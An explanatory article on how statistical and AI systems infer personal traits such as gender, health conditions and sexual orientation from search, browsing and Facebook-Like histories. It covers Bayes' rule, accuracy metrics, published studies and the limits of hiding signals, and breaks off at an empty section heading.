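# How AI Systems Infer Personal Traits from Browsing and Search Histories

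## What it means to infer a trait from a person's history

Trait inference is the prediction of facts about a person, such as age, gender, religion, income or a health condition, from records of what that person does. When the record is a list of searches, pages and videos, the prediction can concern things that the person never typed. Take an invented week from one history:

- a search for compression socks for standing all day
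- a search for blackout curtains
- a visit to a page of hospital parking charges
- a video of stretches for lower back pain, played at 4:40 in the morning
- a search for wide-fit slip-on shoes
- a search for whether cooked rice freezes well
- a visit to a Sunday bus timetable

No trait is stated in the history, but the sock search is probably more common among nurses than among other people, which makes it a signal for nursing. Several other lines are signals for nursing too, though the one about rice could come from anyone. A system trained on many histories, together with facts about the people behind them, might infer that this person is a nurse on night shifts, and therefore probably a woman of working age on a middle income. It might just as well infer that she is pregnant, since swollen feet, an aching back, broken sleep, hospital appointments and a nursery that needs darkening would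 also explain the list. The person could also be a man who works in a warehouse and whose father is in hospital.

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, describe a large US retailer that predicted customers' pregnancies from their shopping records and sent them related offers. They point out that such mail could reveal an unmarried woman's pregnancy to a family that would not accept it, or wrongly suggest that she is pregnant.

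### Stated, observed and inferred data

Stated data are what a person declares, such as a birth date on a sign-up form. Observed data are what a system records of the person's behaviour. Inferred data are what a system concludes from the two. *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services* (2014) reports both stated and observed data for one group of search users. At sign-up, 94% had given an age group, 86% a gender and only 57% an occupation. The search log added facts they had never declared, such as that 47% of them searched at least once a day. If a system worked out an occupation for the 43% who had not given one, that would be inferred data.

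Some schemes make finer distinctions. In a message to a web-standards group on privacy vocabulary, Pandit (2023) listed the European data-protection bodies' categories as provided, observed, derived and inferred data. On the usual reading, an age calculated from a birth date is derived, and an age guessed from searches is inferred.

Researchers mostly grade their predictions against what users state about themselves, which is not always true. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2007), in *Demographic Prediction Based on User's Browsing Behavior*, warned that user profiles may contain fake information. If a fifteen-year-old claims to be nineteen, a correct inference counts as an error. Sometimes the traits they check against are also guesses. Kosinski and colleagues decided users' ethnic origin by looking at their profile pictures, and their sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field on Facebook.

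### What a history holds, and who holds it

A search log typically records the words of each query, the time, and the result the user clicked, along with a user or session identifier. A browser's history lists the addresses of pages and when the user visited them. A video service also records what played and for how long.

Small details in a person's history, such as the click that follows a search, can matter more than the query. *Who Does What on the Web* (Goel, Hofman and Sirer, 2012) cites earlier work on Americans who search for "wagner". The women most likely want the composer and the men a company that makes paint sprayers, which becomes clear only from the next click. The full address of a page matters too. *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2017) used a month of browsing or phone logs from 7,633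 Americans but, for privacy, kept only the domain of each site, so two people who read Wikipedia for the same length of time looked identical, whatever the articles were about.

Many parties hold some part of this record:

- Search engines hold queries and clicks.
- Browser makers can hold the whole list of visits when a user synchronises it between devices.
- Extensions, the small add-ons that people install in a browser, can often read the address of every page. Their forerunners were the toolbars that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo! distributed, which, as Goel and colleagues note, yielded complete histories for millions of users.
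- Ad trackers, pieces of code that many unrelated sites load from the same company, record visits across all those sites.
- Internet providers and mobile carriers can log at least the domains.
- Data brokers buy records from several sources and merge them.
- AI assistants keep the questions that people put to them, often in full sentences with the reason for asking attached.

Browsing histories grow quickly. Goel and colleagues studied a panel of about 250,000 people over a year, and the median member viewed 5,100 pages.

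### Three routes from a history to a trait

Direct correlation infers a trait from a single item. If people who read X tend to be Y, a reader of X is somewhat more likely than average to be Y. Similarity uses the whole pattern of a history. If a history resembles those of five hundred known nurses, the system treats its owner as a probable nurse, even if no single page has much to do with nursing. Association uses data about people connected to the person, such as friends or others in the same home. It relies on homophily, the tendency of connected people to share traits. Hinds and Joinson (2018) note in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* that other people's data may therefore reveal a trait the person has kept private.

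A single direct correlation is usually weak. Hu and colleagues quote a survey in which 74% of women and 58% of men looked for health information online. In a population that is half women, learning that someone has looked for health information raises the chance that they are a woman from 50% to 74/(74 + 58), or 56%. Systems make more accurate inferences by combining many such signals.

Commercial audience data take a similar form. Quantcast, an audience-measurement company, gives each website a score for each demographic group, and a score above 100 means that the group visits the site more than it visits the average site. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) worked in the opposite direction, from a trait to a history. It gave an artificial account the browsing history of someone earning over $150,000 a year by having it visit sites that such people frequent, then tested whether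 Google's search results changed.

### Predicting without explaining

None of these routes requires a causal link between the signal and the trait, only that the two occurred together in the data from which the system learned. Kosinski and colleagues studied the Facebook Likes (public clicks of approval on pages or posts) of 58,466 US volunteers. A Like for "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of a high intelligence score, though the researchers saw no obvious connection between the two. Fewer than 5% of the users they labelled gay had Likes for explicitly gay groups, so the model relied on popular items such as "Britney Spears", each only moderately indicative, to predict sexual orientation. Avoiding revealing pages is therefore weak protection against such predictions.

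Nobody knows when an unexplained correlation will stop holding. In *Inferring the Demographics of Search Users*, Bi, Shokouhi and colleagues (2013) trained a model on Facebook Likes and applied it to two weeks of Bing searches, after translating both Likes and searches into 219 topic categories. Their state-by-state estimates of political leaning correlated at 0.72 with Gallup's polling, which is good for a model trained without any searcher's stated politics. The most noticeable error was in Oregon, partly because of a burst of searches about the "civil war", which is the name of a college football rivalry there.

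A correlation that holds for a group can be false of an individual member. In the health survey, women searched for health information more than men did, but a rule that labelled every health searcher a woman would be wrong about 44% of them. Narrower signals help somewhat. Hu and colleagues found that pages in the category "Health" had mostly female readers, while pages in its subcategory for men's health had mostly male readers. Even the narrower signal would mislabel some people, because some women read about men's health.

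### How to read the scores

A system's error rate depends on how one counts errors. Suppose 20 people in a group of 100 work nights, and a system reads all 100 histories and identifies 25 people as night workers.

| | Predicted to work nights | Predicted not to | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works nights | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Does not | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, which here is 15 + 70 out of 100, or 85%. The base rate of night work is 20%, so answering "no" for everyone, without looking at their histories, would be 80% accurate. The system beats this majority baseline by only five points. For rarer traits, the gap can vanish. In the sample of Kalimeri and colleagues, 92.1% of people did not smoke, so answering "non-smoker" for everyone would be 92.1% accurate.

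F1 looks only at how well the system handles the trait in question. It combines precision, the share of positive calls that are right (15 of 25, or 0.60), with recall, the share of true cases that the system finds (15 of 20, or 0.75):

F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

A model that always predicts "no" finds no night workers, so its F1 is 0. When a trait has several values, such as five age groups, researchers often compute F1 for each value and average the results to get the macro F1.

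AUC measures how well a system ranks people. Here, it is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen person from the 20 who work nights above a randomly chosen person from the 80 who do not, with a tie counting as half. The two groups form 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. The system ranks 15 × 70 = 1,050 of them correctly and ties on 500, so its AUC is (1,050 + 250)/1,600, or 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5. Real systems usually produce a graded score for each person, so they have fewer ties.

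AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing systems but easy to misread. If only 2% of people worked nights, the same system, with the same rates of hits and false alarms, would still have an AUC of 0.81, but only about one in nine of its positive calls would be right. In one of the best-known results in this field, Kosinski and colleagues wrote that their model "correctly discriminates between homosexual and heterosexual men in 88% of cases". The 88% is an AUC, so it measures how often the model ranks the two men correctly in pairs made up of one man from each group, not the share of all men it labels correctly. In their data, 4.3% of the men were labeled homosexual, so calling every man heterosexual would have been 95.7% accurate without identifying a single homosexual man.

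The number of categories also affects the score. Kalimeri and colleagues got an AUC of 0.60 for income with eight brackets and 0.70 after merging them into two. For age, they got 0.71 with six groups and 0.86 with a single split at 49. For gender, which already had two categories, they got 0.90. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (2024) used 13 browser attributes and no browsing history. It reports AUCs of 0.66 to 0.68 for gender and 0.55 for being aged 35 to 54, which is barely above guessing.

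### Origins

Attempts to infer the traits of anonymous web users go back at least to a 1999 workshop paper, Murray and Durrell's *Inferring Demographic Attributes of Anonymous Internet Users* (2000). The commercial interest came from behavioural advertising, which selects ads based on a person's past online activity as well as the page they are viewing. By the mid-2000s, firms such as Tacoda Systems, Claria and Revenue Science were selling it. Advertisers wanted to know users' age and gender, which users were reluctant to give. In 2006 Microsoft showed a tool that predicted both from searches and page views. KDnuggets' *Microsoft Adlab Demo* (2006), an item in a data-mining newsletter, gives the tool's output for the search "Data Mining" as 54% male and 46% female.

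A 2007 Microsoft study by Hu and colleagues became the standard reference. It used one week of visits to a large website by 189,480 users who had stated their age and gender. A model trained on half of these users learned to estimate the age and gender makeup of each page's audience. It then predicted each remaining user's traits from the pages that user had opened. Most users had opened fewer than 30 pages, so a last step adjusted each prediction towards those for similar users and similar pages. That step raised the macro F1 from 0.70 to 0.80 for gender and from 0.46 to 0.60 for age (though the F1 scores printed for the five age groups average nearer 0.57). The study's recall figures work out to an accuracy of about 80% for gender, compared with 55.3% for always guessing "male".

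*I know what you did last summer* (2007) showed that simple classifiers could map a series of searches to gender, age and location. Used together, they narrowed the list of people who might have typed the searches to a set 300 to 600 times smaller than chance would allow. KDnuggets' *Group rips Microsoft over Internet user profiling research* (2007) reported a warning from Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, that Microsoft's research on profiling internet users could help repressive governments identify anonymous dissidents.

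By October 2018, Hinds and Joinson had found 327 studies that predicted demographic traits from digital traces of all kinds, including social media posts and phone logs. Of these, 241 dealt with gender and 157 with age, compared with 13 for income, 9 for health and 8 for religion.

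## How many weak signals combine into a prediction

Bayes' rule is a probability theorem for calculating how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. Its odds form is best for long histories because each additional signal requires only one multiplication.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let T be a trait and S a signal. Among people whose histories contain the signal, the share with the trait is

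P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / P(S)

Here P(T) is the base rate, P(S | T) is the share of people with the trait whose histories contain the signal, and P(S) is the share of all people whose histories contain it. The share without the trait is

P(not T | S) = P(S | not T) × P(not T) / P(S)

P(S) appears in both lines, so dividing the first by the second removes it:

P(T | S) / P(not T | S) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(S | T) / P(S | not T)]

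The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the base rate written as odds, so a base rate of 20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how common the signal is among people with the trait divided by how common it is among people without it. The posterior probability is the posterior odds divided by one plus the posterior odds.

The survey that Hu and colleagues quote found that 74% of women and 58% of men looked for health information, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.28 for being a woman. It also found that 34% of women and 25% of men looked for religious information, a ratio of 1.36. In a population that is half women, the odds that someone who looked for both is a woman are 1 × 1.28 × 1.36 = 1.74, a probability of 63%.

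Multiplying by the second ratio assumes that, among women, those who look for health information are no more or less likely than others to look for religious information, and that the same is true among men. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

Now take a group in which 20% of people work nights. Suppose that a search for blackout curtains appears in 30% of night workers' histories and in 20% of everyone else's, so its ratio is 1.5, and that four other signals have the same ratio. If all five are conditionally independent, a person's estimate rises like this:

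| Signals in the history | Odds of working nights | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 5 | 1.90 | 66% |

Each signal adds at most about ten points, but together they turn an unlikely guess into a probable one. Items that are less common among night workers have ratios below 1 and lower the estimate. Strictly, a missing signal counts too. A history without the curtain search has a ratio of 70/80, or 0.88, which lowers the odds slightly.

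### Overlapping evidence

Signals in a real history are rarely independent. Someone who decides to darken a bedroom may search for blackout curtains, then for curtain rails, window sizes, fitting instructions and a cheaper shop. All five searches come from one decision. If five signals overlap so much that they provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the odds should be 0.25 × 1.5², or 0.56, which is a probability of 36%. A system that treats the signals as independent and multiplies all five ratios would estimate 66%.

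The gap matters more as histories grow. With twenty such signals, the full multiplication gives a probability of 99.9%. If the twenty signals provide only as much evidence as eight independent ones, the correct probability is 86%, so about one in seven of the people given a 99.9% probability would not have the trait.

Ignoring overlap can also rank people in the wrong order. Suppose one person has the five curtain searches and another has three unrelated signals, each with a ratio of 1.5. The second person is more likely to work nights, at 46% against 36%. But multiplying the ratios for all five curtain searches raises the first person's probability to 66% and ranks them higher.

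The method that multiplies every ratio as if the signals were independent is called naive Bayes. It is easy to compute, because each ratio comes from a simple count that ignores all the other signals. Logistic regression, the usual alternative, takes the overlap into account. To see how, take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum:

log odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the signal is in the history and 0 if it is not, each w is that signal's weight, and b is the starting value. Naive Bayes uses the same kind of sum, but a signal with a ratio of 1.5 always adds ln 1.5, or 0.41. Logistic regression chooses all the weights together so that its probabilities fit the training data as well as possible. If histories with all five curtain searches are only 2.25 times as common among night workers as among other people, the five weights should add up to about ln 2.25,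 or 0.81. The model could give each search a weight of 0.16 instead of 0.41, which would make the estimate 36%.

The model can learn to correct for overlap between two signals only if enough people in the training data have one, the other or both. A plain logistic regression cannot learn that two items mean something different together than they do separately, because each item's weight stays the same whatever else is in the history.

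### From a matrix of Likes to a trait

The 2013 study by Kosinski and colleagues applied this kind of model to Facebook Likes. Kalimeri and colleagues call it one of the most influential studies on the subject, and its steps are simple enough to follow in full.

The researchers first built a matrix with a row for each of their 58,466 users and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell held 1 if the user had liked the item and 0 otherwise. Only about 10 million of the 3.3 billion cells, or 0.3%, held a 1.

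They then compressed the matrix by singular value decomposition, a technique that rewrites a large table as the product of three smaller ones:

M ≈ U Σ Vᵀ

Each row of Vᵀ is a component, a weighted list of Likes that tend to occur together. Σ holds the size of each component, and each row of U describes one user in terms of the components. The researchers kept only the 100 largest components, which replaced each user's 55,814 zeros and ones with 100 numbers, an early kind of embedding. This removes much of the overlap between Likes before the regression, because Likes that usually appear together end up in the same components.

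Compression also made it possible to learn from small samples. Only 766 users had said whether their parents stayed together until the user was 21. A regression with 55,814 weights could match all 766 answers and still predict poorly for other people. For this trait, and for drug use and sexual orientation, the researchers cut the number of components to 30.

In the last step they fitted a regression for each trait. For age it had the form

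age = α + β₁C₁ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

where each C is one of the user's 100 numbers. For traits with two values, such as gender, they used logistic regression. They tested each model by splitting the users into ten parts, training on nine and predicting the tenth, until every part had served as the test.

| Trait | AUC | Share of the larger group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| African American or Caucasian | 0.95 | 84% |
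| Male or female | 0.93 | 62% |
| Gay or heterosexual, men | 0.88 | 96% |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 | 65% |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 | 90% |
| Lesbian or heterosexual, women | 0.75 | 98% |
| Parents together or separated | 0.60 | 56% |

The last column gives the majority baseline for accuracy, which does not affect AUC. For traits measured on a scale, the study reports the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. It was 0.75 for age, 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. For openness to experience, one of the five standard personality traits, it was 0.43. When people take the openness questionnaire twice, their two scores correlate at only 0.50, so Likes predicted openness scores almost as well as a second test would.

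Predictions from one randomly chosen Like were better than guessing. Each further Like improved them less than the one before, as would be expected if later Likes increasingly repeat information from earlier ones.

The odds form also explains how the model could do well at ranking gay men above other men even though fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page. A Like for a page called "Being Gay" presumably has a very high likelihood ratio, but it can raise the odds only for the few people who liked that page. For the others, many modest ratios multiplied together can raise the odds by a similar amount.

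### What browsing logs added

Kosinski and colleagues argued that browsing histories and search queries resemble Likes closely enough to reveal similar traits. This was a reasonable guess, but researchers have tested it less than the size of the literature suggests. In their 2018 review, Hinds and Joinson counted 134 studies that predicted gender from social media and only two from search engines. A Like is also a deliberate public endorsement, whereas people may visit a page by accident, on someone else's behalf or because of a misleading headline.

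Before the Facebook study, Hu and colleagues had tried the idea on a week of page visits. They combined the estimates for the pages a user had opened by treating the visits as independent, as naive Bayes does. This assumption is doubtful for visits to the same website, where one article leads to the next. To help correct each estimate, they used the traits of similar users, whom they found by compressing the table of visits with the same kind of decomposition that Kosinski and colleagues later used.

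The words that best distinguished the sexes were "baby", "kids" and "food" for women and "money" and "car" for men. Age was harder to predict, and many of the errors put people in a neighbouring age group. The final model classified 47% of the under-18s correctly and misclassified another 23% as 18 to 24, but it put 4% in the over-49 group. Predictions of both sex and age were more accurate for users who had opened more pages.

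Results from a large news site were less encouraging. Fortuna, Mladenić and Grobelnik (2011), in *User Modeling Combining Access Logs, Page Content and Semantics*, used the logs of a site with 5 million daily visitors, a million of whom had registered and stated facts such as their age, gender and income. For each trait, the researchers sampled equal numbers of users from every group and trained a linear classifier on what those users read, when and where they read it, and on which device. They report the break-even point, the value at which precision and recall are equal.

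| Trait | Groups | Guessing | Break-even point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 2 | 50% | about 70% |
| Age | 5 | 20% | barely above guessing for ages 41 to 50, clearly better for the youngest and oldest |
| Income | 6 | 17% | about 16% for common brackets, 22% for $150,000 and over |

For most income brackets, the classifier did no better than chance. Its limited success with income came largely from the reader's location, which the site derived from the internet address, and much less from the choice of articles. More data did not always help. For women, combining every kind of feature gave a worse result than using only the labels that editors attached to the articles.

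Some records do carry some information about income. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43 between predicted and actual income. The two results use different measures, so they aren't directly comparable. One likely reason for the gap is that a Facebook profile covers music, shops, hobbies and a person's own writing, while the news log covered one site that rich and poor readers visit for the same stories.

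Kalimeri and colleagues come closest to testing the analogy between browsing and Likes, because they measured predictions of some of the same traits by AUC. Their models scored 0.90 for gender, compared with 0.93 from Likes, 0.70 for distinguishing Democrats from Republicans, compared with 0.85, and 0.64 for smoking, compared with 0.73. Browsing therefore predicted gender almost as well as Likes did, but party and smoking much less well. Full page addresses, which their logs lacked, might have narrowed the gap. For education, which had five levels, the models scored 0.59. In a separate analysis of the most active users, adding sites beyond a person's 40 most visited hardly improved accuracy.

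*Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025) applies equally simple methods to the purchases of 4,248 US customers. It records only whether each customer bought from each product category, and trains a separate yes-or-no model for each trait. The models are deliberately basic because the study aims to find a lower limit on the risk. A company with better models could infer more. The survey asked whether the customer, someone in their household or someone who shared the account had diabetes, smoked, or used marijuana or alcohol. A prediction of diabetes can therefore be correct even if the person who placed the orders doesn't have it.

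*Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (2026) uses a larger browsing dataset, with more than nine million events from over two thousand people. Its models have two tasks, which are recognising a user from a session and predicting the next site. The recognition task includes demographic details among its inputs, so the study does not measure how well browsing reveals them.

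### Why rare traits produce false alarms

The prior odds affect the result as much as the signals do. Suppose that 1% of people have a condition, and that a system correctly flags 90% of the people who have it (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly does not flag 90% of the people who don't (its specificity).

Among 10,000 people, 100 have the condition and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 9,900, which is 990 people. Of the 1,080 people flagged, 90 (about 8%) have the condition.

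The odds form gives the same answer with one multiplication. A flag is 9 times (90/10) as common among people with the condition as among people without it. Multiplying the starting odds of 1/99 by 9 gives odds of 0.09, or a probability of 8%. For a flagged person to have a 50% chance of having the condition, the likelihood ratio would have to be 99, which would take twelve independent signals with a ratio of 1.5 each. For night work, which has a base rate of 20%, four such signals would be enough.

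A system can reach such ratios by raising its threshold so that it flags only the people with the highest scores. False alarms then become rare, but the system also misses most of the people who have the trait.

### Pancreatic cancer in Bing searches

*Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma using Signals from Web Search Logs* (Paparrizos, White and Horvitz, 2016) shows the size of that loss most clearly. It tested whether searches about symptoms could predict a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer, which doctors usually find too late. The searches came from logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, from October 2013 to May 2015.

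The logs were anonymous and held no medical records, so the researchers looked for queries such as "just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer". They found 3,203 people who had made such a query, of whom 1,072 had earlier searched for at least one relevant symptom. For comparison, they used about 3 million people who had searched for the symptoms but never for the cancer. They gave the model each positive case's search history only up to a week before the diagnosis query.

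The published counts give likelihood ratios for some of its signals. Searches about pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, appeared in 3.5% of the cancer group's histories and 0.5% of the others', a ratio of nearly 7. The ratio was 3 for smoking and 2 for high blood sugar. Searches about indigestion counted against cancer, because they appeared in 10% of the cancer group's histories and 17% of the others'. But a search for indigestion followed by one for abdominal pain counted in favour of cancer.

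A plain sum of separate weights would miss that sequence, so the researchers gave the model features for the order and timing of searches. They also used boosted decision trees, which can learn from combinations of features. Bing had no birth dates for these users, so one of the strongest features was another classifier's estimate of the chance that the searcher was between 50 and 85.

The AUC was 0.90. Whether that is good enough depends on where one sets the threshold. The study gives the recall at several false-positive rates, a false-positive rate being the share of people without the trait whom a system flags. The numbers of people follow from those rates:

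| False-positive rate | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 52 | 1,020 | 30 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 89 | 983 | 303 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 185 | 887 | 3,025 | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 391 | 681 | 30,250 | 1.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 772 | 300 | 302,505 | 0.3% |

At the strictest setting, the model flags 4.85% of the people who would later report the disease (the cases) and 0.001% of everyone else, a likelihood ratio of about 4,850, which is unusually high. Because only about one person in 2,800 was a case, the odds that a flagged person is a case are still just 1.7 to 1. At the loosest setting shown, the model finds 72% of the cases but raises almost 400 false alarms for each one it finds.

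At the strictest setting, the model found almost as many cases when predicting months earlier. Among the 337 cases with long enough histories, it found 24 when predicting one week before the diagnostic query and 22 when predicting 21 weeks before.

Gigerenzer (2017), in *Can search engine data predict pancreatic cancer?*, objected that readers would take the tiny false-positive rates to mean that an alarm is nearly always right. In his example, ten of 100,000 users have the undetected cancer. With a recall of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the system flags one of the ten and about ten healthy people, so about ten of its eleven alarms are false. He added that better five-year survival would not prove that warnings save lives, because a patient diagnosed earlier lives longer after the diagnosis even if the date of death stays the same.

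Both sides' arithmetic is correct, but they use different base rates. Paparrizos and colleagues had about 35 cases per 100,000 people because they kept only people who had searched for symptoms. Gigerenzer assumed 10 per 100,000. At the strictest setting, about one alarm in three would be correct with his base rate, compared with nearly two in three with theirs.

Even that may overstate the model's performance, because the study left out people who had searched for pancreatic cancer without saying that they had it. These people include worried relatives, students and anxious people, whose histories are probably the easiest to confuse with a patient's. When the researchers trained a model that counted them as negatives, AUC and recall both fell. The diagnoses are also unconfirmed, although more than 40% of the people counted as cases searched for treatments in the following weeks, compared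 with 0.5% of the others at any time.

### Hiding signals

An advertiser can tolerate far more false alarms than a doctor, since an ad shown to the wrong person costs little. In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (2016), Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues rebuilt the model of Kosinski and colleagues with data on 164,883 American Facebook users. They set a correspondingly loose threshold, treating everyone in the top 10% of scores for a trait as a target, and then asked how many Likes a person would have to hide, or "cloak", to avoid being targeted.

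For each target they removed Likes one by one, starting with the one that raised the score most, until the score fell below the cutoff. Averaged over 23 traits, this took 7.5 Likes, or about 2 to 3% of a person's total. Hiding was easier when the inference was wrong:

| Inferred trait | Likes to hide if the inference is right | Likes to hide if it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gay (men) | 10.9 | 3.2 |
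| Muslim | 27.8 | 2.9 |
| Smoker | 9.8 | 5.6 |
| Average of 23 traits | 9.9 | 5.6 |

People who have a trait tend to show it in many of their Likes, so removing the strongest signals still leaves many others. When the model wrongly predicts that someone has the trait, the high score usually comes from a few coincidental Likes.

The low average may make hiding a trait look easier than it is. A person counted as hidden once they left the top 10%, and someone just below that line may still be much more likely than most people to have the trait. The procedure also requires knowing the model's weights, which the company holds, so people who hide what seems revealing to them might pick the wrong items.

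A company could also make hiding harder by choosing a different model. When Chen and colleagues switched from logistic regression to naive Bayes, the average number of Likes a user had to hide to avoid an inference rose from 5.5 to about 50, and for the inference that a user was female, from 12 to 321. The predictions were only slightly less accurate. Naive Bayes counts overlapping Likes repeatedly, which makes its probability estimates overconfident. Typical targets therefore score far above the cutoff, and removing a few Likes barely lowers their scores.

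These experiments used each person's Likes from a single moment. Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, simulated what happens as users add more Likes. They set aside a random half of every user's Likes, trained a model on the rest, hid the Likes that put a user in the top 5%, and then gradually restored the half they had set aside.

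In one example, the model stops classifying a user with 88 Likes as Republican after he hides two of them, "Conservative" and the restaurant chain "Chick-fil-A". Once he has 175 Likes, including "Sarah Palin" and "The Tea Party Patriots", the model classifies him as Republican again. Among people who had hidden the inference that they were male, it stayed hidden for only 57.6% after their Likes increased by 10%, and for 21.5% after their Likes doubled. Among those who had hidden the inference that they were Republican, more than 80% were classified as Republican again.

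This happens because the signals overlap. Overlap reduces what each new signal adds to a prediction, but it also lets other signals replace a hidden one. Goethals and colleagues therefore sorted all pages into 50 groups that tend to be liked by the same people, such as conservative politics or Christian music. As soon as one page in a group needed hiding, they hid the whole group, including pages the user liked later. With this method, gender stayed hidden for 86.6% of the people inferred to be male after their Likes had doubled.

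Hiding whole groups of Likes removes more of the record than hiding individual ones. The user in the example kept 149 of his 175 Likes for other purposes, compared with 173 when he hid only two. Personality predictions based on the remaining Likes became less accurate, though usually only slightly. This could be a drawback for users who want good recommendations but a benefit for those who want privacy.

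The simulation assumes that people's tastes stay the same, because the data do not show when anyone liked a page. Browsing does seem repetitive. *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability* (Kulshrestha, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) analysed the browsing of 2,148 German internet users and calculated that an ideal predictor could correctly name a person's next location on the web about 85% of the time on average. Someone who clears their browser history but returns to their usual sites will soon leave many of the same signals again.

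## How platforms learn to group similar users

The models described so far mostly learned from people whose traits the researchers already knew. A platform that chooses the next video or advertisement usually trains its model to predict what each user will click. The training data doesn't need to identify which users are women or over 60, but the numbers the model stores about each user are often enough to infer this.

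### From a list of events to a predicted click

A typical system gets from a history to a prediction in five steps:

1. **Events.** The platform stores the history as an ordered list. In Meta's advertising system, which Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaTTE*, describe, each event has a time, a type of action (such as a view or a purchase), an item, and the part of the service where it happened.
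2. **Item embeddings.** The model replaces each item with a list of numbers. These are usually random at first, and training adjusts them.
3. **Sequence model.** A further part of the model combines the embeddings of all the items in the history. The simplest way is to average them. Large systems often use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which gives some events more weight than others.
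4. **User embedding.** The result is another list of numbers, whose length stays the same however long the history is.
5. **Predicted click.** The model compares the user embedding u with the embedding v of an item it might show. In the simplest version, it multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the products to get u·v, and converts the sum into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−u·v)).

Training makes these probabilities as accurate as possible by minimising a loss:

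loss = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here N is the number of times the platform showed someone an item, and y is 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not. The loss has no term for personal traits, and it is small when p is high for the clicks and low for the rest.

After each example, training moves the embeddings slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For an item, the change is

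v ← v + η(y − p)u

where η is the step size. A click moves the item's embedding towards the user's, and a missed click moves it away. The move is largest when the prediction was most wrong. Items that attract the same kinds of people therefore end up close together, and so do people who click on similar items.

### A toy example with two numbers per item

Suppose a small online shop averages the embeddings of the products a customer has viewed, and that training has so far produced these embeddings:

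| Product | Embedding |
| --- | --- |
| Nail varnish | (2, 1) |
| Tights | (2, −1) |
| Beard oil | (−2, 1) |
| Neckties | (−2, −1) |
| Tents | (0, 2) |
| Office chairs | (0, −2) |

Four customers have each viewed two products:

| Customer | Products viewed | User embedding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | Nail varnish, tents | (1, 1.5) |
| Beth | Tights, office chairs | (1, −1.5) |
| Carl | Beard oil, tents | (−1, 1.5) |
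| Dan | Neckties, office chairs | (−1, −1.5) |

The first number is positive for both women and negative for both men, although the shop never recorded anyone's gender. The number separates the women from the men because this helps predict clicks. The model gives Anna a 62% chance of clicking on tights and Carl a 3% chance. With only the second number, it would give both 18%.

These products have an obvious link to the trait, but the model can learn to link other products to it too. Suppose the shop adds iron tablets, with a starting embedding of (0, 0), and Anna clicks on them. With a step size of 1 and everything else held fixed, the tablets' embedding moves to (0.5, 0.75). Beth then clicks on them too, which moves it to (1.15, −0.23). Anna likes tents and Beth likes office chairs, so their effects on the second number mostly cancel out, while their effects on the first add up. A new customer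 who has viewed only the iron tablets now gets the same embedding, and the model gives this person a 93% chance of clicking on tights and a 7% chance of clicking on beard oil.

Real embeddings have dozens to thousands of numbers, and a trait usually corresponds to a combination of them, so a person cannot find it just by looking at the numbers.

### When an embedding must contain a trait

In some cases the embedding has to contain the trait for the predictions to be good. Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, proved this with information theory. Let c be the click, ĉ the prediction and d the trait. Then

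if I(c; ĉ) > H(c | d), then I(ĉ; d) > 0

H(c | d) is the uncertainty about the click that remains after learning the trait. I(c; ĉ) is the uncertainty about the click that the prediction removes. If I(c; ĉ) is greater than H(c | d), the prediction must remove some of the same uncertainty that the trait does, so it contains information about the trait. The user embedding also contains this information, because the model computes the prediction from it.

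How much the theorem guarantees depends on how strongly a trait affects clicks. Suppose that half of a site's users are women and that half of all users click on some item, so the uncertainty about a click is one bit. If 90% of the women and 10% of the men click, knowing a user's gender reduces that uncertainty to 0.47 bits, and any model that provides more than 0.47 bits of information about the click must reveal something about gender. If the shares are 60% and 40%, 0.97 bits of uncertainty remain, and the theorem applies only to a model that predicts clicks almost perfectly. Resheff and colleagues conclude that any meaningful recommender leaks any user characteristic, but the theorem doesn't show that much. Researchers have to measure whether a recommender leaks traits that affect clicks only weakly.

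### Recovering the trait

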